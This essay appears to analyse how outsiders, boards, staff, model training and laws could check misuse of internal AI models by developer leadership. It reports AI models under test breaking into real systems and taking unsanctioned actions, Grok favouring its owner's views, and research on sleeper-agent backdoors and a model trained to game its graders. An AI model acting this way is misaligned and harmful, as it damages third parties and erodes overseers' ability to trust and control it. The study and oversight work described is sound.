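Both sides could be mostly right. Two groups looking for the same sort of enzyme may well find the same one without anyone reading a private conversation, especially if experts in the field tell the agents where to look. Records could settle much of the argument by showing who opened the Copenhagen team's conversations, what data went into Claude's training, and what instructions the agents received. Anthropic controls those records. If it published a selection, a sceptic could ask about the rest, and it can't publish its other customers' conversations to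 prove that it didn't use them. An independent examiner with access to the logs could check much more, though it is harder to prove that nobody read the conversations than that somebody did.

Nothing in the dispute shows that Anthropic misused the team's data. But a guilty company could have issued the same denial, so secrecy also hurts honest developers, whose denials get less credit than they deserve.

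### How the 2026 break-ins became known

The incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems give a better idea of what outsiders can detect. Employees or outside testers set the models hacking exercises, and the models then attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to access. Staff did not deliberately misuse the models in these cases, but a break-in can leave much the same traces whether or not a person ordered it.

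| Incident | Who discovered it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems, 9–13 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own security team | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (whose models) |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a review begun on 23 July | 30 July |
| Claude and an OpenAI model take unauthorised actions in British government tests | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests | Early August |

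Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and published its account before it knew who was responsible. Most of the attackers' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the attack was noisy. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

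We cannot know whether OpenAI would have published anything if the victim had noticed nothing. Anthropic did publish in that situation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, in which it found three incidents. In the most serious, Claude took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic had reached before publishing had not detected anything.

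Transcripts of these attacks were in Anthropic's records, in some cases since April. But before the summer, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, so for up to three months the victims, the developer and the firm that ran the test environment did not know what had happened. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for admitting what it found, but it looked because OpenAI had spoken publicly, five days after Hugging Face did.

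The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the models it tested, including attempts to create fake online identities. Because it was running the models itself, it could find these actions without a victim reporting them or the developer admitting to them.

Someone who misused a model on purpose would have a good chance of avoiding discovery by any of these routes. If an internal model read a customer's files, the customer would have no break-in to detect. A company's leaders are unlikely to order a search for their own misconduct, and an outside tester sees only its own tests. The person might also be able to delete the log. But an employee who stole from another company's servers would run much the same risk of being caught as OpenAI's models did, since the victim would have records that the employee doesn't control.

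Even a detailed disclosure covers only what the company chooses to reveal. In a follow-up letter published by his office, US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Full answers to these questions would give a hacker little help.

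### Good reasons for secrecy, and Kokotajlo's objection

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model and can remove its restrictions. Details of how a model finds security holes or designs a pathogen could help people who want to do the same. A company that has spent billions on research can also reasonably object to giving its methods to rivals.

Anthropic cites the last two concerns when it redacts its published safety reports. It says it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company judges the public benefit itself, although some outside reviewers can see the full text and comment on it. METR, for instance, read five passages that the public could not, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated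 R&D" section*.

The safety argument for secrecy is almost as old as OpenAI. In an early email reproduced by Willison (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", so his reasons were partly principled and partly self-interested.

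Kokotajlo used to think that openness would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race, and that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he had changed his mind on both points. He expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months by default, and its leaders to try to extend that period while the AGI builds even stronger systems. They could do this without sinister motives, because they would fear public panic, faster competition and being shut down.

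In those months a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and what to use the AI for. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the AI's aims would differ from what its makers intended and the decision-makers wouldn't realise it. If the AI did what the decision-makers wanted, they would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, but he also describes a smaller temptation, which is to ask the AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier. Their motive at first would be self-protection, and it is easy to imagine a decent person doing this.

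Kokotajlo argues that the White House would probably know the secret, because a project kept from the president would risk being shut down if an employee revealed it. A president who already knew would be more likely to treat that employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, and notes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

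The comparison weakens the argument that secrecy protects a country from its main adversary. It does less to weaken the other reasons for secrecy, since a terrorist group or a small company has no intelligence service like Stalin's. Kokotajlo accepts this. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, but he wants the weights kept secret.

His claim that announcements no longer speed up the race, because rivals are already going about as fast as they can, looks weaker after 2026. Companies that could pause for weeks evidently could go slower, so perhaps they could also go faster. Anthropic acknowledges that showing what is possible and profitable drives investment elsewhere, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead is clearly pushing OpenAI to try harder. In theory, telling rivals how strong they are can also make a race more dangerous. Disclosure therefore has a downside, which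 comes mainly from revealing how capable a model is. Competitors learn very little from being told who may use it and for what.

### What a developer could disclose

A company can be transparent about AI without publishing everything. METR compares disclosure about AI to the way security researchers report a software flaw, telling the people who can fix it first and publishing later. OpenAI did this in July, when it told the software's maker about the flaw its models had exploited and gave the public a rough account of what had happened.

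The facts that would help most against misuse by the people in control can usually be separated from the dangerous details:

| A developer could publish | It could keep back | Why it would help |
|---|---|---|
| That an internal model exists, and roughly what it can do | Weights, training methods, recipes for attacks | Victims and investigators would know what to look for |
| How many people may use it, and in what roles | Names and security arrangements | A shrinking circle of users would be visible |
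| Which safeguards it has removed, and for how many users | Ways of getting round the remaining ones | Outsiders would not mistake tests of the public version for tests of the internal one |
| Whether internal models may read customer data, and how often they did | The data | A false statement would give customers something to sue over |
| What share of internal use goes on research, security, legal work and lobbying | Individual requests and projects | Unusual uses would need an explanation |
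| Serious incidents, and how the company found them | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Other developers would know to search their own records |

Capability scores are the difficult case because rivals would learn from them. Kokotajlo would still have companies publish the scores of their best internal models once those models reach an agreed capability level, together with the argument that they are safe. Stix and colleagues suggest the more cautious option of sharing such information with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies before a company starts using the model internally. That would alert fewer competitors, but if the agencies wanted privileged access to the model themselves, they could not be relied on to protect everyone else's interests.

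A developer could lie in any of these disclosures, but a published number is at least a specific claim that an employee, an auditor or a court can contradict. Legal reporting duties can make lying riskier if somebody is able to check what the developer reports.

Companies are not, overall, moving towards this kind of openness, at least by the best-known measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The 2025 edition added new criteria and new companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group. xAI, one of the new companies, scored 14. The average in 2023 was 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), so the safest reading is that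 the improvement of 2024 did not last.

The index scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, so a company could do well without disclosing an internal model like Model 2. Even about their flagships, companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. IBM scored 95, so an established company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM isn't competing to build the strongest model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored above average, as did those that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

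Anthropic went against the trend in its August 2026 risk report by revealing Model 2, the missing filters and the unmonitored agents, much of which it could have kept secret. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but considers this one a moderately positive sign, provided that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can order an outside review of the report but has not done so.

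## Can internal safeguards restrain the people who run the company?

Anthropic wrote the rules of the trust that could order such a review, and a large enough vote can change them. Every internal safeguard has a similar weakness because someone inside the company set it up, but some are much harder to undo than others. A chief executive may be able to waive an access rule with one message, whereas a company listed in the United States must publicly disclose the removal of a director within four business days.

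To compare the safeguards, it helps to ask of each one whom it binds, who can remove it and whether anyone outside would notice. For a typical frontier developer, the answers are roughly as follows:

| Safeguard | Whom does it bind? | Who can remove it? | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Staff and customers, and leaders only if somebody will enforce the policy against them | Usually the chief executive and the board | A change to a published policy, yes; a private exception, probably not |
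| Boards and trusts | The chief executive, if the members know what is going on and use their powers | Whoever elects the members or can amend the founding documents | A dismissal, yes; a board that asks no questions, no |
| Access rules and logs | Everyone who can't change the permissions | Security staff, often on a leader's orders | Hardly ever |
| Trained refusals | Everyone who uses that version of the model | Anyone who can retrain it or open a version without refusals | Perhaps in a public model, but not in an internal one |
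| Staff | Anyone who needs their help | Leaders, by dismissing them or automating their work | Often, if employees are free to talk |

Access rules and trained refusals apply to every request, but insiders can quietly remove them. A board is harder to remove, but it usually acts only after someone tells it about a problem.

### Policies and access rules

A written policy depends on the people who enforce it. An engineer who breaks the rules by reading a customer's files can expect to be fired. But if the chief executive orders the same search, the people responsible for enforcing the policy are the chief executive's subordinates. Leaders also help write the rules. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

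Publishing a policy helps because everyone can see when it changes. Anthropic could not drop its pledge to pause without attracting criticism, but the public would not see a private exception made for one executive.

Access rules are stronger in one respect, because software enforces them. Someone without permission can't open a helpful-only model, one without guardrails. But the person who grants permission usually has a boss, who could pressure them to allow access. Forethought therefore recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", including controls on who can use helpful-only models.

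A company might require two people from different departments to approve any use of an unrestricted model, and have the system copy its logs to a place where management can't edit them. Unless a committee of the board also receives the logs, a security analyst who finds the chief executive's name beside a strange request has to accuse the most powerful person in the company.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to seizing power. It thinks they would still help, because a measure that already works well and has a convincing argument behind it is harder to remove. Trying to remove one can also alert others. For example, an executive who wants logging switched off has to ask someone to do it, and that person learns of the attempt.

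### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. According to the prospectus it filed in October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, which also lets it choose who fills the remaining seats.

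Each body holds a single special share that carries no right to profits, so the founders can fulfil their pledge to give away most of their wealth without giving up any control. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

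The trust has five seats, for people with no financial interest in the company. In October Lichtenberg counted four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That focus is less of a drawback for preventing misuse by the people who run the company than for preventing accidents. A former central banker may be good at recognising an abuse of office, though perhaps not at telling whether a log is complete.

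Suppose the trustees learn that the chief executive has been using an internal model to read customers' confidential files. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no power to do so in the new prospectus. The trustees would have to persuade their elected directors to act, or replace them with others who would. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in the election of those directors, so on paper the trust could have the chief executive dismissed.

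Anthropic's trustees would have to learn of misuse before they could act on it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The company does have to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements just before the filing. Its examples are handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, neither of which concerns what staff do with a model inside the company.

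The trust has also not always had the board majority it is entitled to. In early October it was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops explains that the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would surely be a conflict, but a vote on who may use a new model might not be. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

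Anthropic's directors, unlike its trustees, may own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Owning shares gives directors a reason to worry about scandal, but also to keep one quiet. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Nasdaq usually requires this committee to be independent, but the trust's power over the board exempts the company, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

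#### How the founders' control ends

According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes. If no majority agrees, the founders' votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement lasts while at least three founders remain in Founder LLC. With only three left, two people would control most shareholder votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

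If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and then the founders' share disappears without compensation, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about a year and a half. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a shareholder takeover of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Because the trigger is founders leaving, founders who abused their position but stayed would keep their vote.

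#### How the trust can be overruled

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes several ways to amend the trust. The trustees could amend it with the agreement of the shareholders or, in the early years, the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The forum calls this a failsafe against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust can restrain anyone.

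By October 2026 it had become harder to tell who could overrule the trust. loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that would let shareholders do so, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get a special class of shares that lets them vote on only a few matters.

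There is a good argument for letting others take away the trustees' powers, because five trustees who elect their own successors could also go wrong, and somebody would need to be able to stop them. But if the trustees ever moved against a popular founder, that founder's colleagues and staff would decide whether the trustees kept their powers. Employees can check their leaders if they are willing to vote against them, but their consent becomes easier to obtain as the company needs fewer of them.

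Outside investors have one power that the founders can't vote down, which is the right to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million worth of its shares if that is less, can sue the directors for failing to balance its purposes. At Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny holding. But the law gives directors a lot of discretion, and shareholders can't sue over misuse that nobody has discovered.

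### OpenAI before and after 2023

Anthropic's trustees might have to act against the company's leadership, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. The directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Under a structure that Altman had helped to design, they had no duty to make money for shareholders. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

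More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, most likely for Microsoft. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but insisting on it might have left them with almost no employees. They had also given the staff hardly any explanation. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board that isn't told about the launch of the company's main product would probably not be told about a secret internal project.

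The board may have been wrong to remove Altman. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. The episode shows how hard it is to use a formal power against a leader whom staff and investors support, whether or not the leader deserves that support.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. A non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation now appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general. This power is aimed at releases, so it does little to restrain internal use.

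Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, which Altman chose, according to Fortune (2026). A critic named Fried told the magazine that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He concedes that they are unlikely to do anything crazy soon, but he thinks a structure should be judged over decades, by imagining less congenial successors. He is less concerned that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, though that has attracted more attention.

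Anthropic's trustees are different people from the directors they elect, so they can judge the board's work with some distance. Most of OpenAI's foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging themselves. But the 2025 reorganisation gave Altman no controlling share. If OpenAI's directors turned against him again, he would have no special vote to use against them, although he might prevail without one.

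### Employees who refuse, resign or talk

The revolt that restored Altman most clearly shows how much power an AI company's staff can have. Employees can also use that power to restrain the company. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, though no regulator had forced it to. It could not easily replace the people who objected.

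Those employees could object because they had found out about the project, which is less likely at a company that restricts access to sensitive work.

Resigning can alert the public to a problem, but it also removes a critic from the company. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism, but Leike was no longer inside OpenAI to see how it responded. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

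Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares.

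OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. While the terms were in force, outsiders could not tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It later promised in its safety framework not to use such clauses to discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. A leader can break such a promise, so legal protection for whistleblowers also matters.

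The more people a leader needs help from, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or tell somebody. The formula used earlier for rare lapses applies here too. If each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling somebody, the chance that at least one does so is 88% with 20 people, 41% with five and 10% with one. Even a workforce of mostly compliant people is therefore a fairly strong check, as long as the work needs many of them.

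The assumption that employees act independently of one another is again doubtful. Colleagues share a culture and a financial interest, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They may also give one another courage, as Google's staff did.

Automation reduces the number of people a leader needs, and the AI systems that replace them may not check the leader independently of one another. A thousand copies of one model will mostly react to the same request in the same way. If the model is willing to help, none of its copies is likely to object, but its refusal could stop the whole project. Amodei raises a similar worry about armies, writing that a fully automated drone force could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

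### A model that should refuse its own developer

Anthropic tries to give Claude some of the reluctance that human employees feel about helping to abuse power. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out how the model should behave and why. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

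Because AI could replace human accomplices, Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to withhold its help as a person could. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider:

- whether the people involved are gaining power by methods widely accepted as fair, or by fraud, coercion or getting around the law;
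- whether courts, elections, a free press or similar checks still apply to them;
- whether they are acting openly or rely on concealment.

Claude should never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the argument for it. This is one of its few absolute prohibitions, and it has to use judgement in less extreme cases. A rule that matters for milder misuse is that Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice, apart from considering the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause the company. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

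If the training works, these provisions bind everyone who uses that version of Claude, including the chief executive. No written policy does that by itself. But Claude can refuse only if it recognises what it is being asked to help with. It can easily recognise a request to help plan a coup, but a request to summarise some contracts looks like ordinary office work unless Claude knows whose contracts they are and why somebody wants the summary.

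Anthropic can also change the model. The constitution asks Claude not to resist correction, retraining or shutdown through Anthropic's legitimate processes. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authority, it should stop helping, but it still should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. These limits matter because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are right, and a model that resisted every change would also preserve its mistakes. But they also mean that Claude can't stop the people who control its training from removing its tendency to refuse.

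Company leaders might not have to retrain Claude to get around its refusals. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. An executive whom Claude refuses could ask for a helpful-only version instead. Whether that works depends on the access rules and on the person who grants permissions.

Trained refusals are therefore most useful when the company also tightly controls retraining and access to unrestricted models. If a company has 5,000 employees and only 20 of them can get round the refusals, the other 4,980 can't misuse the model in ways it recognises and refuses. The 20 would still need time and the help of some colleagues, and they would leave records. As AI takes over research, a model might also do most of the work of training its successor. If it refused an order to insert a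 hidden loyalty, it could block the plan at the most important point. However, a company that had kept an older, more obedient model could use that one instead.

### What insiders did to Grok

Retraining a large model takes effort, but changing its system prompt can take a minute. The system prompt is text that the developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In 2025, several incidents involving Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X, showed how much an insider can do by changing the system prompt.

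In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

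These measures did not prevent the next failure. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", soon after xAI published new instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. It said the update included old instructions encouraging Grok to be blunt and to echo the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views. In this case the company had made the changes itself, apparently without expecting the result.

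Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and saw it look up what Musk had written. He found no instruction to do this in the prompt. He suspected that Grok had reasoned from the fact that xAI, which Musk owned, had built it. The company later gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt. A model can therefore come to favour its owner even if nobody instructs it to.

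Musk also had answers changed openly. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation in July 2025, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, according to a New York Times analysis from September 2025. The newspaper asked Grok political questions under successive versions of the chatbot's prompt and found that by 11 July its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right.

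A review process that employees can't bypass can stop one of them from slanting a model on their own initiative, but it can't stop the owner, who can have the change approved. Slanting a model this way is legal, and newspaper owners have long influenced what their papers print. But readers generally know a newspaper's politics, while many people ask a chatbot for facts and expect a neutral answer.

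Outsiders caught all of these changes within hours or days because they could see Grok's answers on a public network and most of the changes were crude. If an insider had made Grok slightly less favourable to one bill in Congress, users might never have noticed. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check for changes to them, but it doesn't reveal changes made in training or anything about a model that only the company uses.

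### Audits for secret loyalties

Ordinary testing is not enough to find a secret loyalty that somebody has trained into a model, because the behaviour may appear only in rare situations. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, the data it learned from and the code that trained it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In a follow-up, a simple measurement of the models' internal activity distinguished the dangerous cases almost perfectly, although the researchers cautioned that this might not work on models that had acquired such behaviour in another way.

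Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to a realistic audit. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal: getting high scores from the automated systems that graded it in training, even where those systems were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer can, did not.

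The experiment gives some reason for hope, since skilled people with good access found the hidden goal within days. But that goal was not loyalty to a person, and the training data contained clues that the teams could search for. Someone running a company could arrange for auditors to receive incomplete records.

AI can do some of this work, but not yet reliably in published tests. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent given the same task found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

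These rates affect how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the audit finds a loyalty that exists | Remaining chance of a loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.4% |
| 42% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

Passing a weak audit barely changes the odds, but a company could still announce that its model had passed. The 5% figure is invented, and detection rates from a game with a planted goal may not carry over to a real conspiracy. Even a weak audit might deter someone who would lose everything if it caught them.

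An internal audit also depends on who is in charge of it. The safety team can look for a loyalty that a rogue engineer has inserted. But if the chief executive ordered the insertion, the team would be investigating the person who sets its budget, decides what it may see and receives its report. The board could hire its own auditors, but they would need the same access as the three successful teams, and the chief executive's staff would have to provide it.

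## Can outside oversight see how developers use their own models?

The best reason for outside checks with legal force is that courts and regulators don't report to the developer's chief executive. An inspector with the right to see a log can go to a judge if the company refuses, whereas a member of the company's own safety team can only complain or resign.

Binding rules also apply to every competitor, so a company that keeps honest records isn't at a disadvantage against rivals that would prefer not to. They can help an innocent developer back up its denial in a case like the CRISPR dispute. Amodei himself wants checks on both companies and governments.

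Most laws on frontier AI borrow from the regulation of ordinary products, where the danger starts when a product goes on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines the European Union's rules, the laws of California and New York, and a proposed federal law. It describes how a model that never leaves its developer could escape each of them.

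### Does the law cover a model that nobody sells?

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". That seems to cover internal deployment. But a system is a model plus the software around it, and for general-purpose models themselves the Act mentions only placing on the market.

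Kwon and Casper find a way around this in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the legal text. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Almost every internal model has tools and connections around it, so most would qualify. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that neither serve customers nor affect anyone's rights, but it adds that the riskiest models should always meet the relevant obligations.

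The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company might argue that a model that speeds up its engineers is a research tool, but Kwon and Casper think this argument fails because the research serves a product. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, gives arguments for and against covering internal use and considers the question open.

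California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so in practice each company decides what counts. If the test is how many people use a model, giving only five executives access to the strongest one would look like very light use, even though they would have the best opportunity to misuse it.

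### Assessments that go out of date

Engineers can retrain an internal model, connect it to new data or split it into several versions with no release date to prompt a check. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, tries to address this. Companies that sign it promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can include a change in who has access. They must also update their detailed report on a model if a change, such as giving it new tools, materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. But the developer judges what is material, and the first report is due only when the model goes on the market.

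The state laws rely more on scheduled reports. Large developers send regulators a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, and decide for themselves which changes to a model count as substantial. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. Each adjustment is too small to report, but by March the system may be able to do things that nobody assessed.

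Managers may misuse a model by changing its permissions rather than retraining it. Within a minute, an administrator can give an internal model permission to read customers' contracts, and can withdraw that permission before the next quarterly summary.

### Regulators know what companies tell them

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, so regulators depend on the developer's own account. California receives summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in the law that lets the state verify those summaries. If a model stays internal, European officials mostly receive a high-level description of the developer's procedures.

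Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would entitle the Department of Energy to a developer's code, training data and even model weights. The department could use that power only if it knew the company had trained a model the bill covers. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could ignore the bill's other requirements for years without being detected, unless an employee spoke up.

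New York's registration requirement solves part of this problem. Developers have to identify themselves, their main owners and a contact person, but they don't have to list their internal models.

Self-reporting still has some value. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies about it in a quarterly summary takes a legal risk even if nobody can check the summary when it arrives. A former employee or a lawsuit might expose the lie later.

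### What each law requires

California's law is the model for New York's and Illinois's. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with much the same text but added the first compulsory independent audit of AI developers in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

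In early December 2026 the rules stood as follows:

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Coverage disputed; the code includes a signatory's own use, but the detailed report is due only at market release | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
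| Incident reports | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Whistleblowers | An EU directive protects people who report breaches | Protects staff who handle serious risks; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own | Same as California |
| Audits | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
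| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Dates | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

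Only the rules in the first two columns are in force. The United States has no federal equivalent, although President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

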